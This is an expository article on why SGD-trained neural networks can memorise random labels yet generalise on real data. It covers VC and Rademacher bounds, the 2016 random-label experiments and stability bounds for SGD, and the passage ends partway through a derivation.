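# Why neural networks trained by SGD can memorise random labels yet generalise on real data, and why standard generalisation bounds struggle to explain it

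## What a generalisation guarantee is, and what was expected before 2016

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights from examples, such as photographs paired with the names of what they show. A trained network generalises if it also gives right answers on photographs that were not among the examples. Statistical learning theory is the attempt to predict when this will happen. Its best-known guarantees apply to learners whose flexibility is small relative to the amount of data, which is not true of large networks. In 2016, experiments showed that standard image classifiers could fit randomly drawn labels, even though the same networks, trained in the same way, predicted well when the labels were real. The guarantees available at the time could not distinguish these two cases.

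### Training error, test error and the gap

In supervised classification, a learner receives n examples, each an input x with a label y, and produces a function f that labels new inputs. The theory assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution and that new inputs come from the same distribution. A loss function scores each prediction, and the simplest one assigns 1 to a mistake and 0 to a correct label. The training error is the average loss over the n examples, the test error is the expected loss on a fresh draw, and the generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. When the gap is small, the training error, computed from the examples, is a good estimate of the test error, which can't be computed exactly without knowing the distribution. A classifier with a small gap can still be inaccurate. For example, choosing between two labels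 by coin toss gives almost no gap but is wrong half the time.

The 0-or-1 loss is no help in adjusting weights, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves it exactly where it was. Training therefore works on a smooth substitute that also rewards confidence in the correct label. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one example z, or a small batch, computes the slope of the substitute loss ℓ with respect to every weight, and moves the weights w a short step downhill:

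w ← w − η∇ℓ(w, z), where η is the step size.

It then does the same with the next example, for many passes through the data.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a simple example. Inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. One learner memorises n = 1,000 training examples, returns the stored label for any input it has seen and predicts +1 for everything else. Its training error is 0, but its test error is 1/2, no better than guessing, because a new input is almost never one it has stored. Suppose we add a second learner, which looks for a cut-off that separates the −1s from the +1s. Its training error is also 0, so training error alone cannot distinguish it from the first learner. But its test error is around one in a thousand, because the cut-off has to fall between the nearest training examples on either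 side of 0.5.

### A function fixed in advance and a function chosen afterwards

Suppose somebody writes down the rule "+1 above 0.6, otherwise −1" before seeing any data. The rule is wrong on inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, so its test error is 10%. Each example is an independent trial with a 10% chance of a mistake, and the training error is the average of 1,000 such trials. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how far an average of this kind can stray:

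P(|training error − test error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 4.3 percentage points at n = 1,000 and 0.43 points at n = 100,000. The gap shrinks like 1/√n, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller.

The inequality holds only if the choice of function did not depend on the examples. The list-keeping learner violates this condition, and its gap is 1/2 at every n. The same problem can arise without a stored list. If 1,000 functions each guess at random between two labels on 10 examples, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. A learner that picks the best performer will then have a training error of zero, even though its function does no better than chance on new examples. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *Deep learning* that once the data have selected the function,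 its training error is a biased estimate of its test error, and the law of large numbers no longer applies directly.

A second, independent set of examples avoids this problem. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does apply to a trained function if the examples used to evaluate it were not used in training. That is why practitioners keep a test set. But a test set only measures the error of a finished network. It can't be used to explain why the error is low or to predict in advance when it will be.

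### Uniform convergence

The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which requires training and test error to be close simultaneously for every function in F, the set of all functions the learner could return. This is more than is strictly needed, but it guarantees that the two errors are close for whichever function the learner picks. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) established the connection between uniform convergence and learning by minimising training error, in work that generalised an older theorem about empirical distributions.

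For a finite F the proof takes two lines. Each function has a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²) of straying by ε, and the chance that at least one of them strays is no more than the sum of the separate chances. This second step is the union bound. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, solves for the gap and obtains, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|test error − training error| ≤ √( (ln(2|F|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ) for every f in F.

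In the running example, let F be 1,000 evenly spaced cut-offs. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 7.3 points, against 4.3 for a single function fixed in advance. With a million cut-offs, it would be 9.4 points. The bound grows slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of functions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the same form, √(complexity/n), recurs with different measures of complexity in the numerator.

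The bound is tighter for functions that make no mistakes on the training set. A function with test error above ε classifies all n training examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εn), so with probability 1 − δ every function with zero training error has test error at most (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/n. For the 1,000 cut-offs, this bound is 1 percentage point instead of 7.3.

Real cut-offs can sit anywhere on the line, so there are infinitely many of them, and counting them as above gives no useful bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings instead of functions. A cut-off can split 1,000 points on a line in only 1,001 ways, out of 2^1000 conceivable labellings. To make this count sufficient, the proof compares a function's error on the sample with its error on an imaginary second sample of n examples, so that only its labels on those 2n points matter. The union bound then runs over labellings.

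The VC dimension d summarises how fast the count grows. It is the size of the largest set of points on which F can produce all 2^d labellings. For cut-offs d = 1: with two points, no cut-off gives +1 to the left one and −1 to the right one. For a class containing every possible stored list d is infinite. When d is finite and n is at least d, the number of labellings is at most (en/d)^d, a polynomial in n, and with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

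test error ≤ training error + √( C·(d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

for a universal constant C. With the constants that von Luxburg and Schölkopf use, and the exact count of labellings, the bound for cut-offs comes to about 21 points at n = 1,000 and 2.5 at n = 100,000. That is loose, but it covers an infinite class.

A class of functions with few parameters can have a large VC dimension. Zhao gives the standard example of the functions sign(sin(ax)), which have a single parameter a but infinite VC dimension, because the wave can oscillate arbitrarily fast. For the networks people use in practice, however, VC dimension grows with the number of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues report that for networks with piecewise-linear units, it grows like p·L, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the number of weights and L the number of layers.

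VC dimension takes the worst case over all possible inputs. Rademacher complexity looks at the inputs that the distribution actually supplies. Give each input xᵢ a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and see how well the best function in F can match the signs:

R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

For functions with values ±1 the quantity inside is 1 minus twice the share of mismatches. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a function that ignores the signs. The bound, which Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, prove with a slightly different normalisation, is

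test error ≤ training error + R(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The random signs are in effect random labels. If, for nearly every assignment of signs, F contains a function that matches it, then R(F) is close to 1 and the inequality allows any test error. A better proof of uniform convergence over the same F would not help much, because Rademacher complexity also bounds the expected worst gap in F from below, up to constants and a term of order 1/√n, as Bartlett and colleagues state.

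### Vacuous bounds, and true bounds that explain nothing

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a theorem that the test error is at most 3 is correct but gives no information. Such a bound is called vacuous. For two equally common classes, a useful bound must be below 1/2, because random guessing already achieves that error rate.

A computer stores each weight in, say, 32 bits, so a network with p weights belongs to a finite class of at most 2^(32p) functions, and the union bound applies directly. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, it limits the generalisation gap to about 15, or 1,500 percentage points. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires at least 11 examples per weight. The sharper version of the bound, for networks with zero training error, requires 22 examples per weight. The VC bound has the same weakness. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020)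 describes it as rigorous, with minimal assumptions, but vacuous for modern networks, because their VC dimension is typically much larger than the number of examples.

Even a numerically reasonable bound can fail to explain generalisation. Uniform convergence bounds the gap between training and test error for the worst function in F, which the learner may never come close to choosing. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) observes that one function with low training error and high test error is enough to make the bound loose for all the others. Restricting F to the functions that training actually produces would help, but identifying those functions is most of the original problem.

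In the classical theorems, uniform convergence is sufficient for learning, and it is also necessary if learning must succeed under every distribution. That condition is easy to miss when the theorem is stated briefly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state the result as an equivalence, in which minimising training error over F works in the limit of large n if and only if the VC dimension of F is finite. Bartlett and colleagues give a matching lower bound of order √(d/n), but it holds for some distribution chosen to be difficult, and photographs need not be distributed that way. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes, it seems correctly, that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still be unable to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution.

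### What people expected of large networks

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied this theory to neural networks with N threshold units and W weights in all. They proved that if the number of training examples n is at least (32W/ε)·ln(32N/ε) and the network gets all but a fraction ε/2 of them right, then with near certainty its test error is at most ε. They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, any learning algorithm given fewer than about W/ε examples will fail on some distributions. The first result requires some 33 million examples to guarantee 90% accuracy for a network with 10,000 weights and 100 units. Baum and Haussler called the 32 an overestimate, dropped the constant and the logarithm, and suggested about ten examples per weight for the same accuracy. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already proposed this rule of thumb,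 and it appeared to work fairly well in practice.

Textbooks turned the bounds into advice. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) summarises the common reading, that a model should be complex enough to reach a low training error but not so complex that its VC dimension or Rademacher complexity becomes too large. Test error plotted against model size should then form a U-shaped curve. Anyone who wanted a model with more weights than training examples had to restrict it explicitly, for instance by weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, or by early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the data completely. Bartlett and colleagues recall that most classical texts also warned that a model which fits noisy data too closely will predict badly.

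Practice did not entirely agree, and Peter Bartlett, then at the Australian National University, took the disagreement seriously. In a conference paper, *For valid generalization*, he remarked that networks often performed well with considerably fewer examples than weights, and that the VC bounds therefore seemed loose. The journal version, Bartlett (1998), *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, develops the alternative of its subtitle, that the size of the weights matters more than their number. The argument uses the fact that a network outputs a real number before anyone reduces it to a label. It counts a training example as correct only if the output has the right sign and is also some distance from zero. Suppose the magnitudes of the weights entering each unit sum to at most A. For a network with ℓ layers and k inputs, the gap between test error and this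 stricter training error then shrinks like

(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √(ln k / n),

up to logarithmic factors, with c a constant. The number of units appears nowhere in the formula. A two-layer network of unlimited width has infinite VC dimension and can still satisfy the bound, provided its weights stay small. The price is the exponent, which is 3 for two layers and 15 for five, so the guarantee deteriorates fast with depth. It is still a uniform convergence bound, over a class that weight size defines, and Bartlett took it as support for weight decay and early stopping. It left open why a network trained without either should end up with small weights.

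Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) tested this expectation in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), using SGD with momentum and no explicit regularisation, and made the hidden layer progressively wider. On MNIST, with 50,000 training images reduced to 100 pixels each, 32 hidden units (3,520 weights) were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the network widened further, although on the classical account it should have risen, because a wider network could not fit the training data any better. The gap between training and test error did not grow even once the weights outnumbered the examples, which on MNIST happens at 455 units.

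They also tested whether test error fell with width only because wider networks could better represent the true labelling. They relabelled the data to agree with a small trained network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10), which any larger network can represent exactly, and test error still fell with width. They then changed 5% of the labels at random, so that the extra capacity could be used to fit noise, and saw no significant overfitting. These checks used only 2,000 training images and averages over five runs, so they can't exclude a small effect, but test error did not follow the predicted U-shaped curve. Weight decay lowered test error slightly without changing the trend. Replacing SGD with a method that uses all the examples at every step gave almost identical results, which is evidence against the idea that SGD's randomness was responsible.

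Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the number of weights did not control capacity. They argued that most weight settings that give a large network zero training error would predict new data terribly, so the optimiser must be finding unusually simple ones, perhaps those of small norm (a measure of the overall size of the weights). They said they did not know the right measure of simplicity, and they had randomised only one label in twenty.

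## The random-label experiments of 2016

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals, who worked mostly at Google, described simple experiments in which all the labels were randomised. Two years earlier, Neyshabur and colleagues had randomised one label in twenty. The 2016 paper won a best-paper award at a leading machine learning conference in 2017. Hartford's slides on the paper quote the conference's summary review, which called it "groundbreaking work", and list the reviewers' scores as 10, 9 and 10. Theorists already knew that a network with enough weights can store arbitrary labels, but Zhang and colleagues were surprised that ordinary training found such weights without any adjustment.

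### The test and the data

Statisticians use randomisation tests to check whether a pattern in their data is real. They shuffle the labels, which destroys any relation to the inputs, then repeat the analysis and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to the whole training procedure. They copied a training set, gave every image in the copy a random class label, and trained the same network on the original and on the copy. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and it kept that label throughout training. Nothing in the copy could help label a new photograph, so they expected training on it to fail or at least slow down a lot.

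They used six versions of the data:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partially corrupted labels: with probability p, an image's label gives way to one drawn uniformly from all the classes.
- Random labels: the same with p = 1.
- Shuffled pixels: one fixed rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every training and test image.
- Random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image, which leaves only its collection of colours.
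- Gaussian: random noise, with the mean and variance of the real images, in place of every image.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. After cropping, each image was 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 2,352 numbers. Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are well-known image classifiers. Both are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The others were multilayer perceptrons, which connect every unit to every unit in the next layer. They had one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each network had between 24 and 35 weights per training image.

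The training method was SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The step size began at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and shrank by 5% after every pass through the data. Practitioners normally tune such settings, called hyperparameters, to the task, but Zhang and colleagues left them unchanged when they switched from true to random labels. They also ran the random-label test on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with the full-sized Inception V3 network.

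### What the networks did

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, without weight decay or any artificial enlargement of the training set.

| Network | Weights | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
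| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception reached 100% training accuracy with both real and random labels, so one could not tell from its training error which labels it had seen. Its generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, with chance variation of about 0.3 points in either direction on 10,000 test images, so the test accuracy with random labels is what one would expect from guessing.

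With real labels, the perceptrons did far better than chance but still had a gap of nearly 50 points between training and test accuracy. The contrast with random labels is much greater for the convolutional networks, so the common summary that "the same networks generalise well on real labels" fits them better than it fits the perceptrons.

On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random training labels, or about 1.2 million of them. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With real labels and no regularisation, its accuracy was 99.53% on the training set and 59.80% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues thought that some tuning would probably have raised the training accuracy on random labels to 100%.

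Random labels slowed training only slightly. The training loss stayed high for longer at the start, when the network's errors were large and had no common pattern. But the labels stayed the same from one pass to the next, and after several passes the network began to fit them and then converged quickly. Networks started to fit noise images sooner than randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because photographs of the same kind of object resemble each other, which makes it harder to give them different labels, whereas noise images are already far apart.

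The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every corruption level p. The time needed to do so rose with p, but by no more than a factor of about four for the three networks plotted. Test error rose steadily with p, reaching 90% at full corruption. At p = 0.5, about 45% of the labels are wrong, since one random draw in ten picks the right class. A network that fits all of these wrong labels still predicts better than chance on test data, so memorising part of the data does not erase what the network has learned from the rest.

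Zhang and colleagues also concluded that whatever makes the training loss easy to minimise can't be what makes networks generalise. SGD minimises it almost as easily on random labels, where there is nothing to learn, as on real ones.

### Turning regularisers on and off

The standard advice for a model with more weights than examples was to restrict it explicitly. To see how much the networks' success depended on this, Zhang and colleagues trained the networks with and without weight decay, dropout (which disables a random selection of units at each step) and data augmentation (which trains on altered copies of the images, such as cropped, recoloured or rotated ones).

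Random cropping and weight decay made only a small difference to test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Inception scored 89.05% with both and 85.75% with neither, while AlexNet dropped from 81.22% to 76.07%. Weight decay changed the perceptrons' accuracy by less than one point. Early stopping did not help on this data set. Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer within a batch, raised Inception's accuracy by three or four points, even though its designers did not intend it as a regulariser.

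Regularisation had a larger effect on ImageNet. Test accuracy was 77.84% with all three regularisers, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 59.80% with none. Augmentation accounts for most of the 18-point difference. Unlike the other two regularisers, it supplies extra information, namely that a dog is still a dog when the picture is shifted or slightly darker. Early stopping might also have added a few points, since test accuracy without regularisers peaked at 63.16% during training before settling at 59.80%. Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a potential gain because they identified the peak using the test set.

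*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* also tested whether regularisers prevent a network from fitting random labels. With the default amount of weight decay, Inception and the larger perceptron still fitted 100% of the random labels on CIFAR-10, and the smaller perceptron fitted 99.21%. AlexNet failed to converge. Inception fitted 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, but both runs needed more passes through the data and a decay setting, apparently for the step size, raised from 0.95 to 0.999. On ImageNet, a network with both dropout and weight decay still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

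Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the generalisation gap. It does seem unnecessary if generalising means doing much better than chance. However, the unregularised ImageNet network had a gap of 40 points, and any explanation of why accuracy was 78% instead of 60% has to consider the regularisers. The claim that regularisation is insufficient holds for the amounts people normally use, but a strong enough weight decay would stop any network from fitting anything, and AlexNet shows that even the default amount can be enough.

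### A network with 2n + d weights that fits any labels

The experiments tried only a few random labellings out of the 10^50,000 that are possible on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a theorem that covers all of them, for a much simpler network. Its units compute max(t, 0), which is zero when t is negative and equal to t otherwise. Such a unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For n examples with d numbers each, the network has one hidden layer of n units and the output

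c(x) = w₁·max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

All n units share the same d weights a, which turn an input x into a single number a·x. Each unit also has its own threshold b and output weight w, so the network has 2n + d weights in all.

Suppose n = 3 and d = 2, the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), and we want the outputs 1, 0 and 1. Setting a = (1, 1) puts the inputs at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. (Some choice of a always keeps distinct inputs apart, because each pair of inputs rules out only a thin slice of the possible choices.) Now place one threshold just before each point: 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The input at 1 exceeds only the first threshold, so only one unit responds to it. Two units respond to the input at 2, and all three to the input at 3. The output weights must then satisfy

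0.5·w₁ = 1

1.5·w₁ + 0.5·w₂ = 0

2.5·w₁ + 1.5·w₂ + 0.5·w₃ = 1.

The first equation gives w₁ = 2, the second then gives w₂ = −6, and the third gives w₃ = 10. Each equation adds one new unknown with a non-zero coefficient, so there is a solution for any numbers on the right-hand side. For instance, changing the third label to 0 only changes w₃, to 8. The same argument works for any n, because the matrix of coefficients has zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers on it, and such a matrix is always invertible.

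On CIFAR-10, 2n + d is 102,352, about a sixteenth of the number of weights in the small Inception network. Zhang and colleagues also describe a deeper version with k layers, each with on the order of n/k units, and the total number of weights is still proportional to n + d. Both networks are constructed by hand, so they don't imply that SGD would find the weights or that a convolutional network could do the same. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

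Results of this kind are much older than 2016. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) traces them back to networks of threshold units. In these networks, n/d hidden units, rounded up, are enough to fit any two-class labelling of n points in d dimensions, provided the points are in general position (roughly, with no unlucky alignments among them). For data the size of CIFAR-10, this means 22 units. Baum published the result in 1988, a year before he and Haussler proposed ten examples per weight.

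Later constructions use smaller networks. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved that a three-layer ReLU network needs only about √n hidden units for most data sets, although the number of weights is still of order n. According to Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, about √n weights are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs are not too close together. If the inputs can be arbitrarily close, the number of weights must be of order n, so 2n + d is within a constant factor of the minimum.

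Yang and Yang's construction stores n labels in √n weights by writing a whole block of labels as one long binary number, putting that number into a single weight, and using the later layers to read the digits back out. A real computer can't fit a long block into one weight. To distinguish all 10^50,000 labellings, a network needs at least 5,191 weights of 32 bits each. The small Inception network has more than 300 times as many.

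### Why a guarantee that ignores the labels must allow a gap of 0.9

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished the paper with additions in *Communications of the ACM*, as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. The new version explains how the experiment tests any proposed measure of generalisation. If the measure has the same value after training on the real labels as after training on the random ones, it can't be a good measure, because a network can generalise only in the first case.

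For guarantees, this leads to a definite number. Consider a theorem which states that, for every distribution of examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error − training error ≤ B.

Suppose B depends on the number of examples, the network, the training procedure and perhaps the training images, but not on the labels.

Such a theorem also applies to photographs with uniformly random labels, because the examples are still independent draws from one distribution and the theorem does not require labels to be related to images. On this distribution every function has a test error of exactly 0.9, because no function can predict a uniform draw from ten classes better than chance. The small Inception network has a training error of 0, so the gap is 0.9 and the theorem can be true only if B is at least 0.9.

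Restoring the real labels leaves the number of examples, the network, the procedure and the images unchanged, so B is unchanged too. The theorem still allows a gap of 0.9, although the actual gap is 0.14. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives an error rate of 0.9, so the guarantee is vacuous. For ImageNet, the same calculation puts B at 0.95 or more.

The probability δ cannot account for the large gap, which appears every time the network fits the random labels rather than only on an unlucky draw. The argument applies to any true theorem of this form, however it is proved. It depends on the experimental finding that this network and this procedure reach zero training error on random labels. It therefore doesn't apply to AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge.

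In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) summarise the result by asking what one can deduce about a network's performance on new examples from its training performance. They answer that it could be "nothing at all".

Random labels are the extreme case of a more general point that Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn set out for philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). If the labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier has an error rate of q, a function that fits all the training labels has a gap of at least q between its training error and its expected error on new data. No bound on the gap can then fall below q for such a learner, however large the training set.

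The random-label experiments show that SGD can reach a large set of functions across all possible labellings. Zhang and colleagues call the size of this set the network's effective capacity. If it were small, the classical account could explain the good results on real labels by uniform convergence over this set, even if the network could represent many more functions. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theory would then also predict a small gap between training and test error on random labels. Test error there has to be 90%, so training error would have to be high as well, and it was zero. The functions SGD reaches on real labels could still form a much smaller set, but the experiment does not test whether they do.

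The experiment rules out the explanation that large networks generalise because their class of functions is simple, but it does not contradict any theorem. The classical guarantees never covered classes this large, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a learner without such a guarantee may still do well on particular distributions.

### What happens to Rademacher complexity and VC dimension

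Rademacher complexity, R(F), measures how well the functions in a class F can match random signs. The random-label experiment is almost the same test, with ten classes instead of two. When networks can fit nearly any random labels, R(F) is close to 1, and the bound allows any test error.

The 2016 paper reports experiments with ten classes and extrapolates from them to two. The 2021 version handles this step more carefully by applying the complexity measure to the losses instead of the outputs. A family of networks that can fit any labels can also be right on any chosen subset of the images and wrong on the rest. Its losses, which are 0 or 1, can therefore match any pattern of signs as closely as those values allow, which gives a complexity of 1/2. The general form of the bound doubles this, so the result is again 1.

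With 122,352 weights, the construction above can fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their true labels and all 10,000 test images with wrong ones. The resulting function makes no mistakes on the training set and is wrong on every test image. Nobody expects SGD to find this function from the training set, but the bound is so bad because uniform convergence over all networks of that size has to cover it.

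For VC dimension, consider two classes again, and suppose that the networks can fit a randomly drawn labelling of the n training inputs at least half the time. Then they can produce at least half of the 2^n possible labellings. A class with VC dimension d can produce at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

labellings of n points, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. This sum reaches half of 2^n only when d is about n/2. The VC dimension is then at least about 25,000 on a training set of 50,000. With the constants that von Luxburg and Schölkopf use, a class with this many labellings gets a bound on the gap of at least 1.7. Adding data doesn't help if the network can fit random labels on the larger set as well.

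### What the argument leaves open

The argument needs B to be the same for both sets of labels. But training on different labels leads to different weights, so a bound computed from the trained weights could be 0.2 for the network with real labels and 0.95 for the one with random labels, and both could be correct. Bartlett's 1998 bound, which depends on the size of the weights, is of this type. Zhang and colleagues dismissed it rather quickly, arguing that it does not cover ReLU networks and that later extensions to other norms did not "seem to explain" what they observed. They did not compute any of these bounds for their networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a remark by Mikhail Belkin, who studies models that fit their data exactly, that the random-label results do not yet rule out data-dependent bounds such as those based on margins.

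The wording of the claim also changed between the two versions. The 2016 version stated that the experiments rule out VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability as possible explanations, while the 2021 version referred to "several standard generalization bounds". The later wording is more accurate because one can also compute Rademacher complexity for a smaller class that depends on the data, and the experiments don't rule out an explanation based on that.

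A theorem can also avoid having to cover random labels by assuming something about the data distribution. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the perceptron, a linear classifier that Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1958. Its training rule is an early form of SGD. In the 1960s theorists proved that it generalises if some linear function labels all the data correctly, including unseen data. Uniformly random labels violate this assumption, so the theorem does not have to allow for them. Zhang and colleagues knew of no comparable result for networks with many layers. Their 2021 survey of later work lists tighter bounds, studies of the solutions that SGD tends to find and a growing number of experiments, but still no full mathematical account.

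*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) examines formulas that estimate test error using only the training set, the learned function and the class that function belongs to. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, any such formula is off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

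A rough calculation suggests where the 1/8 comes from. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs and the class can produce every labelling of them. A training set of d/2 examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen. One algorithm may label all the unseen inputs correctly, while another may get half of them wrong, for a test error of at least 1/4. If both return the same function from the same training set, under different true labellings, the formula must give the same estimate for both, so it will be off by at least 1/8 for one of them.

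A formula could still be accurate for SGD on photographs, but its accuracy would then depend on some fact about SGD or about photographs, which would itself need explaining. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution, though they acknowledge that other researchers read their theorems differently.

A generalisation bound that takes account of the training algorithm but ignores the labels cannot explain why a network generalises on real labels and not on random ones. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection to uniform stability, which is a property of the training algorithm alone. Two of them, Hardt and Recht, had recently helped to prove a generalisation guarantee for SGD based on uniform stability.

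## Stability bounds for SGD, 2015 to 2026

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bases its guarantee on how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced, rather than on how many functions the network can represent. If no single example has much influence, the network can't have memorised its examples one by one, and its loss on them should be close to its loss on new ones. The bounds depend on the number and size of the training steps, and the number of weights does not appear in them.

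### Uniform stability and why it bounds the gap

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002, for methods that minimise a regularised loss exactly. Hardt and colleagues adapted it to randomised procedures such as SGD. Write A(S) for the weights that a procedure A produces from a dataset S, and f(w; z) for the loss of weights w on an example z. The procedure is ε-uniformly stable if

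E[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z) ] ≤ ε

for every example z and every two datasets S and S′ of size n that differ in at most one example. The expectation averages only over the procedure's own randomness, such as the order in which SGD picks examples. A learner that ignores its data has ε = 0. The learner that keeps a list of its examples and predicts +1 for everything else has ε = 1 under the 0-or-1 loss, because deleting a −1 input from the list raises its loss on that input from 0 to 1.

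To see why ε bounds the expected gap, draw a training set S and one extra example z′ from the same distribution. Let S′ be a copy of S in which z′ takes the place of the i-th example. The expected test loss of A(S) is the average of f(A(S); z′), because A(S) has never seen z′. The expected loss of A(S) on its own i-th example equals the average of f(A(S′); z′), because z′ is the i-th example of S′, and S′ has the same distribution as S. The two datasets differ in one place, so the two averages differ by at most ε. This is true for every i, and therefore

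|expected test loss − expected training loss| ≤ ε.

The result holds on average over training sets and applies to whichever loss f denotes. The theorems below require a smooth loss, so they don't directly bound the error rate.

### Two runs that differ in one example

Hardt and colleagues compare two runs of SGD, one on S and one on S′, that start from the same weights and pick the same positions in the same order. At step t, the step size is α_t and the distance between the two sets of weights is δ_t. They assume that the slope of the loss with respect to the weights never exceeds L, so the losses differ by at most L·δ_T after T steps. They also assume that the loss is β-smooth, which means that its slope at two points differs by at most β times the distance between them.

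With probability 1/n, a step uses the one example on which the datasets differ. Each run then moves by at most α_t·L, possibly in opposite directions, so the distance between them grows by at most 2α_t·L. Otherwise both runs use the same example, and the distance can't grow if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and α_t is at most 2/β. For the loss βw²/2, a step takes w to (1 − α_tβ)w, which multiplies the distance by |1 − α_tβ|, a factor of at most 1.

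The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2α_t·L/n per step. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives the bound for convex losses:

ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

With a constant step size α, this bound is 2L²α times the number of passes through the data. For L = 1 and 50 passes, it is 0.1 at α = 0.001 and 1 at α = 0.01. If the loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction, as weight decay ensures for a convex loss, each shared step pulls the runs together, and ε is at most 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts.

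Classical theory, going back to Nemirovski and Yudin, covered only a single pass, in which SGD uses each example once. It guarantees an expected test loss within DL/√n of the best possible, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. For smooth convex losses, *Train faster, generalize better* extends this to many passes with suitably smaller steps, though the bound is larger by a factor between √2 and √3.

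### The bound for networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Where it curves downwards, like −βw²/2, a gradient step of size α_t takes w to (1 + α_t·β)w, so two runs move apart even when they use the same example. Smoothness guarantees only that such a step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 + α_t·β.

Hardt and colleagues control this growth by assuming that the step sizes shrink at least as fast as c/t, for some constant c, and by using the fact that SGD usually takes a while to reach the differing example. The chance that it does so within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. The loss is assumed to lie between 0 and 1, so if the runs separate that early, the proof simply charges the maximum difference of 1. If they don't, the distance is still zero at step t₀, by which time the steps are already small. From then on

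E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ (1 + βc/t)·E[δ_t] + 2cL/(tn).

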